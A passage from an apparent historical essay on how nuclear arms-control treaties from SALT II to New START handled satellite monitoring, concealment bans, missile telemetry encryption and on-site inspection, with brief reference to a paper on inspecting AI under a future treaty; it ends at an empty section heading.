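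Early in 1979, after the revolution in Iran, the United States lost its monitoring stations there. The stations had constantly monitored for launches of Soviet ICBMs, which flew east from Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, toward the Kamchatka peninsula. Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, a former director of the Defense Intelligence Agency whom Robinson quotes, said the stations also provided the warning that sent American aircraft from Alaska to observe the end of a flight. He thought stations in Turkey would be almost useless because the Caucasus mountains were in the way.

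The Carter administration hoped to fill part of the gap with U-2 aircraft based in Pakistan. An official admitted to Robinson that the aircraft's antennas were much less sensitive than a ground station's and that crews would need notice of a test well in advance. Washington then cut off aid to Pakistan over its uranium enrichment program, which put the bases in doubt. Ships and radars in the Pacific could still track the warheads' descent, but they were in the wrong place to observe the first-stage burn, when the missile was closest to its full launch weight.

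Robinson also reported that the Soviets were developing a "tape bucket", a capsule that would record telemetry on board and parachute to the ground. If it worked, foreign stations might have no signal to record, encrypted or not.

### The bargain of December 1978

Admiral Stansfield Turner, the director of the CIA, reportedly pressed hardest in Washington for a ban on encryption. He warned the White House that without a ban he would have to tell the Senate how hard the treaty would be to verify. This was a serious threat because a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. In October 1978 the Soviets reportedly rejected even a milder proposal.

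Vance discussed the question with Gromyko in Geneva on December 22, 1978. According to Vance (1978), in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State*, Gromyko had by then indicated that the two sides could agree to ban any denial of telemetry that impeded verification. Disputes could go to the consultative commission. But he had not yet acknowledged that denying telemetry could ever impede verification, and he had not withdrawn the Soviet claim that telemetry was irrelevant to it. Under that claim, the ban would not have prohibited any denial of telemetry.

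The next day, Vance tried to close this gap with an example, telling Gromyko that the practice of July 29 would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. Vance (1978) reports in *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* that Gromyko "did not contradict" him and promised to recommend the modified language to the Politburo. Carter wrote on his copy, "They seem not to want an agreement at this time."

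Gromyko's silence was poor evidence that the two sides shared an interpretation. He had not agreed to anything about the July test and could later say so. The meeting also took place two days after the second encrypted flight on Kaiser's list, so the Soviets were not acting as if they considered encryption forbidden.

The Americans also gave more than one account of the July test. When the April 1979 encryption became public, officials told Kaiser that it did not matter whether the Soviets encoded data from an old system like the SS-18 "for the next 10 years". They cared about new and modified missiles, and Kaiser reports that in April the Soviets had accepted a ban on encoding the relevant signals from those. This is consistent with what Vance told Gromyko if Vance meant that the same practice would impede verification when applied to a new missile. But a Senate aide critical of the treaty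 asked how the United States could be sure that a test involved an old missile if the Soviets had encoded some of the data that identified it. The officials answered that other intelligence devices could recognize a familiar missile. That was probably true of an unchanged SS-18, but it was less reassuring for a missile that differed from an old one by 6 percent.

### What Article XV allowed

Article XV of SALT II repeats the three 1972 paragraphs on the use of NTM, non-interference and deliberate concealment. The new material is in the attached agreed statements and common understandings. The leaders who signed the treaty also signed these, whereas in SALT I the Americans had relied on unilateral declarations.

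One agreed statement defines deliberate concealment as measures carried out deliberately to hinder or impede verification by NTM. This wording helped the complaining side, since a measure could hinder verification without making it impossible. Another agreed statement permits testing decoys and other devices for getting past missile defenses. Such devices are meant to deceive radars, so testing them might otherwise have counted as concealment.

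The two governments also settled an argument left over from SALT I by confirming that the ban on concealment covered all the treaty's provisions, including those associated with testing. The ban specifically included attempts to hide which ICBM went with which launcher. This protected the counting rule for MIRVs. Another understanding included the ban on silo shelters that had ended the Minuteman dispute.

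*SALT II* has a separate understanding on telemetry. It lets each party transmit test data however it likes, including with encryption, but bars "deliberate denial of telemetric information" whenever such denial "impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". It mentions encryption only as an example of denial, so it probably would have covered the tape capsule too, although Robinson, writing two months before the signing, reported that the draft did not rule the capsule out.

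A government could encrypt a channel unless the other government needed the data to verify the treaty's limits. Data on accuracy could be encrypted because the treaty did not limit accuracy, and Robinson says Soviet negotiators had used this example themselves. Data needed to calculate throw-weight had to be readable. But the same measurement sometimes reveals both kinds of information. Fuel flow helps an analyst calculate launch-weight, and it also shows how well the engine performs, which the treaty did not limit.

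The negotiators did not list the protected measurements. Graybeal had defended this sort of vagueness, but it meant the Soviets could encrypt a channel and claim, truthfully or not, that they did not know it mattered. The Americans could correct them only by revealing that the channel was important.

### Two objections to the rule

Lieutenant General Edward Rowny represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the negotiations and retired in June 1979 because he could not support the result. The Press' *General quits over S.A.L.T* (1979) described his departure as an apparent blow to Carter's chances in the Senate. Rowny had wanted a ban on all encryption. In *Engineer Memoirs*, an interview about his career, he calls the December 1978 compromise on telemetry a "Catch 22" because the Soviets promised not to encrypt information covered by the treaty's provisions, and then refused to let the provisions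 cover what the Americans wanted to know.

Rowny was right that the protection for telemetry could be no wider than the treaty's limits, but he went too far in calling the arrangement meaningless. The provisions covered launch-weight, throw-weight and the number of reentry vehicles, and an analyst needs a good deal of telemetry to measure them. The Soviets could still encrypt the rest of the signal, which was valuable to the Pentagon whether or not it bore on any treaty. They had little reason to give up this information without getting something in return, and they could have asked why a treaty on missile numbers should oblige them to reveal their engineering.

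The official who spoke to Robinson raised a different problem, which seems to me more serious for the treaty. He asked how the United States could be certain that encrypted channels were unrelated to verification. The Soviets were using one-time codes, which are practically impossible to break if the user handles them properly. Only the Soviet testers knew what was in an encrypted channel, so the Americans could not judge whether the rule allowed its encryption.

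### The case for adequate verification

A Senate staff member told Robinson that the president considered the treaty "adequately" rather than totally verifiable. On this view, any violation large enough to endanger the United States would be detected before the Soviets had completed it, and a smaller one would be insignificant. Graham called this a fraud and accused administration officials of redefining verification to suit themselves.

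Les Aspin, a Democratic congressman from Wisconsin, argued in *The Verification of the SALT II Agreement* (Scientific American, 1979) that American NTM were ample to detect any Soviet attempt to gain a significant military advantage by violating the treaty. Turner, the CIA director, was in a more awkward position because his agency had to supply most of the evidence for adequate verification, and he had wanted a tougher rule on encryption than the one he got.

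The fullest statement of the argument is *SALT II: Verification* (1979), by Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman of Ohio State University. They defined adequate verification as the level at which the chance of timely discovery is high enough to deter a significant violation. A government therefore needs only a reasonable suspicion, not courtroom proof, to ask questions, and the other side's answers become part of the evidence. Milburn and Watman also argued that checking a treaty requires less information than planning for a war, so a loss to military intelligence is not automatically a loss to verification. They thought many complaints about the Iranian stations confused the two kinds of loss.

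They supported this with a calculation. A new weapon has to pass through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and the United States had some chance of detecting every stage except research. Even on the pessimistic assumption that each of the other four stages had a 50 percent chance of escaping notice, the chance that all four would escape was 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent.

The arithmetic is correct only if the four chances are independent. A government that is good at hiding a factory may also be good at hiding a test, and then the true figure is between 6 and 50 percent. Still, Milburn and Watman were persuasive about secret missiles. Testing a long-range missile takes years, and radars, infrared satellites and ships near the target area could observe the tests without telemetry. Satellites could also intercept some telemetry.

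But detecting a missile is easier than classifying it. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification* points out that American analysts took more than two years to establish the SS-19's characteristics, even before large-scale encryption and the loss of the monitoring stations in Iran. Estimates of the volume of existing Soviet ICBMs were reportedly uncertain by about 10 percent, so the paper questions how anyone could verify a 5 percent change.

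This was a good question. If an old missile's throw-weight is estimated at 1,000 kilograms, give or take 10 percent, its true value is between 900 and 1,100. If a new missile's throw-weight is known to be exactly 1,100, the increase could be anything from zero to 22 percent. The uncertainty is smaller if the same instruments measured both missiles, because the same error affects both figures and partly cancels out in the comparison. That requires readable data from old tests as well as new ones.

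The Senate seemed to be growing less worried about verification of SALT II in the summer of 1979. Time's *Spies in the Sky* (1979) suggested that the treaty's fate might depend on whether the United States could detect cheating. Senator Barry Goldwater studied the question and decided that the treaty was adequately verifiable, as Aviation Week & Space Technology's *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate* reported. He still intended to vote against it, so verification had evidently never been the main objection for some opponents.

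The Senate did not vote on SALT II. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and Carter withdrew the treaty the following month, according to *Carter and Brezhnev sign the SALT II treaty*. Rowny says in *Edward L. Rowny* that the treaty had already been "dead in the water" for several months. Both governments then said they would respect its terms anyway, and only this political commitment supported Article XV in the 1980s.

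### The SS-25

The Soviet Union named the SS-24, an ICBM with ten warheads, as its one permitted new type. It also tested the SS-25, a road-mobile, solid-fuel missile with a single warhead. The United States called the SS-25 a second new type, which the treaty forbade. The Soviet Union answered that it was a modernized SS-13, a solid-fuel missile from the 1960s.

The Soviet answer had some basis in the treaty. A government could change a missile's guidance, materials and warhead and put it on a truck, and it would still count as the old type if its stages, fuel, dimensions and weights matched. The dispute was over whether they matched, and throw-weight was the hardest of these to measure from outside.

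President Ronald Reagan reported seven Soviet arms control violations to Congress on January 23, 1984. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT*, the report counted telemetry encryption among them, and the SS-25 was the main concern. The Soviets had encrypted more than 90 percent of the data from its tests. The foundation, a conservative research institute, infers that they did so to keep the United States from verifying that the missile was new, but the Soviets also had an ordinary military reason to conceal how their latest missile performed.

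SALT II covered encryption under its ban on deliberate concealment, which applied only to measures that impeded verification. The treaty banned interference with NTM separately. The Heritage Foundation also conflates the two bans when it describes encryption as interference with American NTM. Jamming a receiver would be interference, but a tester who encrypts his own signal leaves the receiver working.

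On that condition, Washington had a stronger case over the SS-25 than it ever had over the SS-18. The treaty's provisions plainly covered throw-weight, even by the standard Rowny found inadequate. If the Soviets had encrypted the data needed to calculate it, they had broken their commitment. One possible defense was that the unencrypted data might have contained everything an analyst needed. Ninety percent is a suspicious share to encrypt, but the figure alone does not show which measurements were encrypted.

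The administration first called the SS-25 a probable violation of the limit on new types, and in 1985 it dropped the word "probable". It also argued that the missile broke the rules even if it was, as Moscow claimed, a version of an existing type. If an existing type of missile carried a single warhead and a device for aiming it, *SALT II* required the reentry vehicle to weigh at least half the throw-weight. This rule was meant to stop a government from testing a missile with one light warhead and later using the spare capacity to add more. The 1984 report based the throw-weight charge on a single test for which the United States had data.

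By confidently declaring in these findings that the SS-25 was a new type, the Americans made it easier to reply that encryption had not stopped them from verifying anything. They could answer that the agreed definition of concealment included measures meant to hinder verification, as well as those that prevented it completely. Analysts who reach a conclusion late, from one readable test, have been hindered. But nobody had the authority to rule on the point. The Soviets kept to their account of the SS-13, and within days of the 1984 report they published their own list of American violations, including the stationing of new missiles in Western Europe.

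Reagan continued to observe the treaty's numerical limits for two more years. The treaty would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it. In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base decisions about its strategic forces on the limits, citing Soviet violations. In November 1986 the United States equipped another B-52 with long-range cruise missiles, which put it over the combined limit of 1,320 on MIRV launchers and bombers carrying such missiles.

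The encryption rule had changed Soviet testing very little by then. If Lofton's figure was right, the Soviets had encoded 94 percent of the radio channels in an SS-18 test before they signed the treaty. Afterward, they encrypted over 90 percent of the data from the SS-25. These figures may not measure quite the same thing, and an unratified treaty was a poor test of any clause. But ratification would not have solved the underlying problem. The rule allowed governments that complied with it to encrypt most of what their missiles transmitted, so an encrypted test was weak evidence of cheating, and the data that might have strengthened that evidence was itself encrypted.

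The rule did give the Americans written Soviet acceptance that withholding telemetry could violate a treaty. In 1978, Gromyko had still maintained that telemetry had nothing to do with verification. START I, signed in 1991, kept the rule's principle but banned nearly all telemetry encryption, regardless of each channel's purpose.

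## Open roofs, data tapes and wider treaties, 1987–1996

President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on December 8, 1987. It required both countries to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. It also ended the old deadlock over inspectors by letting each side send teams to missile bases the other had listed, for 13 years. American inspectors moved in beside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk to monitor what left it.

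Inspectors could visit only the places a treaty named, so governments still needed national technical means (NTM) to monitor everywhere else. In the INF Treaty and START I, they also agreed to make it easier to monitor each other with satellites and receivers.

### Opening the roofs of missile garages

The INF Treaty left a gap in verification at the bases of the SS-25, the road-mobile missile whose encrypted tests had caused a dispute under SALT II. The treaty did not cover the SS-25 because its range was too long, and American inspectors could visit only those SS-25 bases that had once held banned missiles. According to the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message from the President of the United States* (1988), the SS-25's first stage looked from the outside like that of the SS-20, a three-warhead missile that the treaty banned. The Soviets kept SS-25 launchers in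 garages, and satellite images could not show which missile was under a closed roof.

The ban on concealment did not solve this problem. Article XII of the treaty, in the text published by the Reagan Library (1987), repeats the 1972 promises to use NTM lawfully and not to interfere with them. It bans concealment measures that impede verification and drops the word "deliberate", so a government could no longer defend a cover by claiming an innocent motive. But it exempts covers used within a deployment area for normal training, maintenance and operations, including weather shelters for missiles and launchers, a description that fits launcher garages well.

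The negotiators therefore added a cooperative measure, an agreed act that makes treaty-limited items easier for the other side's NTM to see. Either side could request this at a base for road-mobile missiles with ranges above 5,500 kilometers. Within six hours of the request, the other side had to open the roofs of all the launcher garages there and bring the missiles out into the open on their launchers. The roofs had to stay open and the missiles in view until twelve hours after the request, which gave a satellite at least six hours to pass over. Each side could make six requests a year, for one base at a time. The United States had no road-mobile missiles of that range, so in practice the measure applied only to Soviet bases.

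A base commander hiding an SS-20 could have driven its launcher into the woods within six hours. But he would have had to do so whenever a request came, on roads that a satellite might be photographing, and he could not know which base the Americans would choose next. Opening the roofs made garages a bad hiding place but gave the Americans no way to search the woods. Cloud could also spoil a request, and the treaty did not grant a replacement.

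The duty was also temporary. It would end when a treaty on strategic arms took effect or after three years, whichever came first. The INF Treaty entered into force on June 1, 1988, so the duty lapsed in June 1991, by which time both sides were supposed to have destroyed their intermediate-range missiles. START I contained a similar duty but did not take effect until December 1994, so for about three and a half years neither treaty required anyone to open a roof. The University of Oslo's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)* explains in a note that Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had inherited strategic weapons from the Soviet Union and had to ratify START I before it could take effect.

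### Displays under START I

President George Bush and Gorbachev signed START I on July 31, 1991. The treaty, reproduced in Equipo Nizkor's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, limited each side to 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers and to 6,000 warheads, under agreed counting rules. It also capped the total throw-weight of each side's missiles at 3,600 metric tons.

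Article IX copies the 1972 promise of non-interference word for word. American officials interpreted this to mean that a party could not destroy, blind or jam the other's NTM. Their article-by-article commentary, which the Federation of American Scientists has published, also says that NTM had to respect legal principles such as a state's right not to have its airspace violated.

The same article bans concealment measures that impede verification, again without the word "deliberate". The ban expressly covers test ranges, where a party may not hide missiles, mobile launchers, or the connection between a missile and its launcher. The article exempts cover and concealment practices at ICBM bases and in deployment areas, as well as environmental shelters for strategic arms. This exemption was much wider than the one in SALT I, which protected only certain current practices. Under START I, a government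 could introduce a new kind of cover at its ICBM bases without breaking the ban.

Mobile missiles probably explain the change. A government puts missiles on trucks and trains so that an enemy cannot find and destroy them in a surprise attack, and it will not agree to leave them permanently in view. A short display on request let the other side count some of them without exposing the whole force.

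Article XII of START I set out what each side had to display when the other asked. For road-mobile launchers, the host had to open the garage roofs and park the launchers next to the garages or halfway out of them. It had to pull rail-mobile launchers out of their sheds as complete trains. At a chosen air base, it had to bring every heavy bomber into the open, except those it could not readily move because of maintenance or operations. The United States had many heavy bombers, so this time both sides had something to display. The host had to begin the display within 12 hours of the request and continue it until 18 hours after the request. Each side could make seven requests a year, no more than two of them for the same base.

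A display was useful mainly because the two sides had also agreed on where mobile missiles could be based. Each side had to base its road-mobile launchers in "restricted areas" of no more than five square kilometers, with at most ten launchers in each. It declared how many launchers belonged to each area and could build only enough garage space for that number. If a government had declared eight launchers for an area, a photograph showing nine would reveal a violation, but one showing six would prove little, because the other two might be out on a training drive.

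Each request could cover at most 10 percent of a side's deployed road-mobile launchers, all at one base. Suppose a country has ten bases of equal size and keeps extra launchers in the garages at one of them. If the other side uses all seven of its yearly requests on different bases chosen at random, it has a 70 percent chance of picking the right one that year. If it makes a new random choice the next year, its chance over the two years is 91 percent. These are upper limits, because the country might move the extra launchers during the 12 hours, and the other side would also want to use some requests on bombers.

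In a crisis, either government could declare an "operational dispersal", sending its forces out of their bases and suspending displays, most inspections and nearly all notifications. The treaty did not limit the number or length of these dispersals, but the two sides agreed that they would be rare and used only when a side feared for the survival of its forces. Within 30 days after a dispersal ended, the other side could request two extra displays.

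### Reading the whole signal

START I took a similar approach to missile tests. Under Article X, a tester had to make measurements on board the missile and broadcast all of them. The article banned encryption, jamming, and narrow beams that could be received in only a few places. It also banned encapsulation, which means recording data on board for recovery after the flight. This ban covered the "tape bucket" that had worried American officials in 1979.

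Each side could encrypt or encapsulate some data in up to eleven flight tests a year, and a test that used both counted as two. No more than four of the eleven could involve any one type of missile that had ever flown with a "self-contained dispensing mechanism", the powered section that aims and releases the warheads.

These exceptions did not cover the data analysts needed most. The US Department of State's *Protocol on Telemetric Information* (2002), which gives the detailed rules as later amended, banned encrypting data about how a missile's stages or dispensing mechanism worked. A tester could encrypt only data from the front section, which carries the warheads, and only after it had separated from the rest of the missile. This was allowed only for missile types no longer in service and for two flights a year of one current type. Article X also barred a tester from including data about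 the stages in the signal from a reentry vehicle.

The rule on encapsulation allowed testers to record data on board while a reentry vehicle entered the atmosphere because they could not transmit it during that phase. The air around the vehicle becomes so hot that it forms plasma, an electrically charged gas that blocks radio signals. American negotiators also obtained an exception for the Minuteman II, which recorded reentry vehicle data throughout its flight. Redesigning the missile would have been difficult and expensive, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, another official American commentary.

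After each missile test, the testing side had 50 days to hand over tapes of everything the missile had broadcast. The two sides later extended the deadline to 65 days through START I's consultative body, the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission. Each side also agreed to supply the other with machines for playing the tapes and to install them at its own expense. The annexes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Telemetric Information* list demonstrations of this equipment in Washington in August 1992 and in Moscow in January 1993.

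A tape of unlabeled numbers is hard to use, so the testing side also had 65 days to supply "interpretive data". Telemetry arrives in repeating blocks called frames, each with many measurements in fixed positions. The tester had to describe the layout of the frames and the method of encoding, except for signals from reentry vehicles. It had to name only the measurements that showed the acceleration of the stages and dispensing mechanism, when they separated, and when the missile released its reentry vehicles. It also had to provide the formulas for converting those measurements into physical units.

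By the same deadline, the tester had to supply a profile of the missile's acceleration, with at least five readings a second and a precision better than 0.1 meters per second squared. In the invented example used earlier for SALT II, a 4,000-kilogram vehicle with 20,000 newtons of thrust accelerates at 5.00 meters per second squared, and at 5.26 after it releases a warhead. An error of 0.1 would put the vehicle's initial mass between about 3,920 and 4,080 kilograms, within 2 percent of the true value, and the jump of 0.26 at the warhead's release would still be visible.

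The analyst would need to know the thrust, and the tester did not have to tell her which channel carried the fuel flow. But she could now read every channel from the stages and search for the right one. Each side also had to report throw-weight figures connected with particular flight tests, so she could check a declared figure, which is easier than working one out herself.

### Why the START I rule worked better than SALT II's

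Under SALT II, an American complaint about encryption depended on what the encrypted channel contained, which only the Soviet testers knew. Under START I, the Americans had to show only that a signal from the missile's stages was encrypted. They no longer had to reveal which channels their analysts relied on, because the Soviets had to leave all signals from the stages readable. Encryption also became much stronger evidence of cheating, because a compliant government now had no reason to encrypt that data.

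The tapes also covered the first-stage burn, which made up for some of what the United States had lost with its stations in Iran.

A government could doctor a tape, but the tape would still have to match whatever the other side's receivers had recorded. American officials cited this kind of check when they explained the rule on encapsulated data. Where possible, the tester had to broadcast the measurements made before and after the plasma phase, so that the other side could judge whether the tape was authentic. Exchanging tapes was therefore safer if both sides could still listen to the tests, and the ban on jamming protected their ability to listen.

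The rule let each government decide what to measure in its own tests. A government could avoid revealing a quantity by not installing an instrument for it, but it would then lose the information too. It still had to provide an acceleration profile, from engineering estimates if necessary. Under START I, both governments also had to hand over missile performance data unrelated to the treaty's limits, which Soviet negotiators had refused to do in the 1970s. Moscow at least received the same data from American tests.

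As a gesture of goodwill, the two sides promised to stop encrypting and jamming telemetry for up to a year, starting 120 days after signing. Once the treaty was in force, the commission spent much of its effort on practical problems. By May 2002 it had adopted at least 48 numbered agreements, including several on playback equipment, tape summaries and spare parts. The commission could change the telemetry rules without a formal amendment as long as the changes did not affect either side's substantive rights.

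### Limits on underground explosions

The United States and the Soviet Union also promised not to interfere with each other's NTM in two older treaties, for which NTM meant mainly seismometers. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, and the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 put the same limit on individual explosions for civilian purposes, such as digging canals. Neither treaty bans concealment, perhaps because underground explosions are already hidden from view.

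A distant seismometer could not settle whether a test had exceeded 150 kilotons, because a tremor's strength depends on the surrounding rock as well as the size of the bomb. In 1988 each government let the other take measurements at its test site. At Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, American monitors placed a cable in the ground near a Soviet nuclear device and measured how quickly the explosion crushed the cable. Soviet monitors did the same in Nevada. According to the Moscow Times (2018), the method gave an accurate estimate of the yield if the monitors knew the local geology. The two sides then agreed on additional verification measures, and the United States ratified the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on December 8, 1990. Both treaties entered into force three days later, more than 14 years after they were signed.

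### Treaties with more than two parties

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) extended the promises on NTM to a much larger group, the 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact that signed it in November 1990. It limited their tanks, artillery, armored combat vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Article XV gives each party the right to use "national or multinational" technical means, forbids the others to interfere with them, and bans concealment that impedes verification. The word "multinational" extended this protection to satellites shared by several states. As in the INF Treaty, the concealment ban exempts covers used for normal training, maintenance and operations.

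The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature in September 1996, would ban all nuclear explosions. Under Article IV, a party may use information from NTM as long as it respects international law, including the sovereignty of states. Parties may not interfere with NTM used in this way, or with the treaty's own international monitoring system. The article does not ban concealment from NTM, and it lets parties protect sensitive sites unrelated to the treaty. The reference to sovereignty goes beyond the wording of the US-Soviet treaties. A government could use it to argue that the ban on interference did not protect, for example, a sensor that foreign agents had buried on its territory.

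The recent paper *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, uses an Uppsala University database of 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. It reports that all 10 non-interference clauses and all 7 concealment bans in the database are in bilateral treaties, and that a multilateral AI treaty protecting NTM would therefore be novel. However, the CFE Treaty is multilateral and contains both kinds of provision, and the CTBT, also multilateral, contains a non-interference clause.

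| Treaty and year of signature | Parties at signature | Non-interference clause | Concealment ban | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | US, USSR | Yes | Yes | Ended in 2002 |
| Interim Agreement, 1972 | US, USSR | Yes | Yes | Expired in 1977 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | US, USSR | Yes | No | In force |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, 1976 | US, USSR | Yes | No | In force |
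| SALT II, 1979 | US, USSR | Yes | Yes | Never entered into force |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | US, USSR | Yes | Yes | Ended in 2019 |
| CFE Treaty, 1990 | 22 states | Yes | Yes | Mostly suspended |
| START I, 1991 | US, USSR | Yes | Yes | Expired in 2009 |
| CTBT, 1996 | Open to all states | Yes | No | Not in force |
| New START, 2010 | US, Russia | Yes | Yes | Expired in 2026 |

The table contains ten non-interference clauses and seven concealment bans, matching the totals given by Andersson Sundén and colleagues. They may have found the right clauses and misclassified two treaties, but they do not name all the treaties they counted, so the match could be a coincidence. They might have treated the CFE Treaty as a bargain between two alliances, since it set equal limits for two groups of states, but that would not explain the CTBT, which any state can join. They are right that such clauses appear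 mostly in bilateral treaties. But the CFE Treaty shows that more than twenty governments could accept both kinds of clause, at least in a treaty that also provided for inspections.

### What is still in force

Few of these commitments are still in force. On February 2, 2019, the United States gave notice that it was withdrawing from the INF Treaty, citing Russian violations, and the treaty lapsed six months later (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2019). START I expired in December 2009 after its 15-year term, and its successor, New START, required the parties to exchange far less telemetry. Russia suspended its participation in the CFE Treaty in 2007 and withdrew in November 2023. The NATO parties responded by suspending the treaty, so at most a handful of other states still apply it.

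The CTBT cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The CTBT is the only treaty in the table that China has signed. Under international law, a state that has signed a treaty should not defeat its purpose before ratifying it. A test explosion would clearly defeat the CTBT's purpose, but it is harder to argue that jamming a satellite would.

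The Threshold Test Ban Treaty and the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty remain in force between the United States and Russia. Both prohibit interference with the means each side uses to check the size of underground nuclear explosions, but neither prohibits concealment. A government could plausibly claim protection from interference for a satellite that monitors a test site, but hardly for one that counts missile silos.

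## New START's telemetry and data exchanges, and their end, 2010–2026

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague on April 8, 2010, four months after START I expired. The treaty took effect on February 5, 2011. It limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, with up to 1,550 warheads among them. Each side could have up to 800 launchers and bombers in all, including launchers without missiles.

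Satellites alone could not check these limits. The treaty counted a launcher as deployed only if it held a missile, and it counted the warheads each missile actually carried. A photograph of a closed silo shows neither the missile nor its warheads. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the two countries still relied on NTM for most of the information they needed. But since the 1980s their treaties had also required them to describe their forces to each other and to let inspectors check the descriptions.

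### Lists, serial numbers and visits

Under New START, each side gave the other a database twice a year with the numbers, types and locations of its missiles, launchers and bombers. The first exchange included coordinates and site diagrams for bases, factories, repair plants and test ranges. Every missile and heavy bomber also had a permanent serial number, called a unique identifier. START I had required such numbers only on missiles for mobile launchers. Between exchanges, the two sides notified each other when a missile left a factory, changed bases, or went into or came out of a launcher.

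These sources could be checked against one another. Suppose the database lists a base with 40 silos, 36 of them loaded. Satellites can confirm the 40 silos. A notification then reports that missile number 1234 has left its silo for a repair plant. Satellite images from that week should show a crane and a transporter at the silo. If they also show this equipment at a second silo, the other government can ask why. Inspectors can later visit the repair plant and read the number on the missile. A government hiding an extra missile would have to leave it unnumbered or reuse another missile's number, and either would expose it if an inspector ever saw it.

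Igor Morić, a physicist at Princeton University, and Matt Korda, who studies nuclear forces at the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, describe the visits in *Inspections without Inspectors* (2025). Each side could make ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons and eight to other sites, such as storage and repair facilities. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one deployed missile, and the host exposed its front section with a cover over the reentry vehicles. The inspectors counted the bumps in the cover and compared the total with the number the host had declared for that missile. If the host said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

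Even a small sample of ten missiles a year makes large-scale cheating risky. Suppose a country has 300 deployed missiles and has put undeclared extra warheads on 30 of them. If inspectors choose one missile at random on each visit, one visit has a 10 percent chance of finding an overloaded missile, and ten visits have a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the country has overloaded only three missiles, the chance over ten visits drops to about 10 percent, but three overloaded missiles would add little to a force of 1,550 warheads.

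The inspections had gaps. After the United States named a base to inspect, Russia had an hour before it had to lock the base down, and American inspectors saw it use that hour to move mobile launchers out. The Russians disliked the hard covers that the Americans put over the reentry vehicles of the Trident II submarine missile, because they suspected a cover might hide more than the eight warheads the missile was supposed to carry.

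### Article X

In Article X of New START, the United States and Russia repeated the promises about NTM from earlier treaties. Each party promises to use its NTM in accordance with international law. It also promises "not to interfere with the national technical means of verification of the other Party" when they operate in accordance with the article, and "not to use concealment measures that impede verification" of the treaty by NTM. The rest of the article, including the rule for test ranges and the exemptions for ICBM bases and environmental shelters, closely follows START I.

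The negotiators again left national technical means (NTM) undefined. Morić and Korda explain that this protected intelligence sources and kept each side a little uncertain about what the other could see.

The larger change was outside Article X. New START dropped START I's open-roof displays of mobile launchers but kept displays of destroyed weapons. For example, a party could remove a bomber from the count by cutting up the fuselage and leaving the pieces in the open for at least 60 days so that satellites could photograph them.

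### Telemetry by agreement

START I required each side to broadcast readable telemetry from nearly every missile test and hand over the tapes. Under Article IX of New START, the parties exchanged telemetry only by mutual agreement and on equal numbers of launches, and the treaty's protocol capped the exchange at five launches a year for each side. If the United States tested four missiles in a year and Russia tested ten, they could exchange data on at most four each, and Russia could withhold data on the other six.

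Under New START's telemetry annex, the testing side decided before each launch whether it might later share the data. If so, it announced the radio frequencies and modulation type in advance and could not encrypt the signal or otherwise deny access to it. For all other launches, it could use "any method of denying access". START I had listed jamming as one such method, so on an ordinary reading New START let the testing side jam foreign receivers as well as encrypt, at least for its own missile's signal.

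New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission, the successor to the commission that had handled SALT disputes, then had to agree on how many launches to exchange data on. Neither side had to provide any recordings until it did. Within 60 days of a decision, both sides handed over their recordings simultaneously, with a description of how the data were arranged and encoded. Because the testing side had announced its frequencies and left the signal readable, the other side could compare the recording with what its own receivers had picked up. The parties did not exchange any data from reentry vehicles, and the annex dropped START I's requirement to supply an acceleration profile.

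As a result, encryption was no longer a warning sign, as it had been under START I. A government could comply fully and still encrypt the telemetry from every test it did not intend to share. It also chose which launches to share, so it could provide data from its oldest missile and withhold data from its newest.

### Why the negotiators accepted less

Verifying New START's limits hardly required telemetry. START I had capped throw-weight and counted warheads by assigning a number to each type of missile, and analysts needed to know what a missile had done in tests to check those rules. New START did not limit throw-weight, and inspectors could look at a missile and count its actual warheads. SALT II's rule protected only telemetry needed for verification, so it would have protected almost none under New START.

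Russia also had more to lose from a full exchange. It was testing new missiles in 2010, while the United States was mostly launching Minuteman III and Trident II missiles that it had deployed decades earlier. Even under equal terms, the United States would have learned more than Russia.

Cost and better relations probably mattered too. The Congressional Research Service's (CRS) *The New START Treaty* describes the whole verification system as "less costly and complex" than START I's. Another CRS report, on monitoring, suggests that the end of the Cold War may have given each government more confidence in the other's intentions.

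American intelligence lost information about new Russian missiles, but this mostly hurt military planning rather than verification, a distinction Milburn and Watman had drawn in 1979. The bargain's weakness was that it made the warhead limit depend heavily on inspectors. If their visits stopped, the remaining telemetry could not replace them, because five recordings of test flights do not show how many warheads sit on several hundred deployed missiles.

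### The exchanges stop

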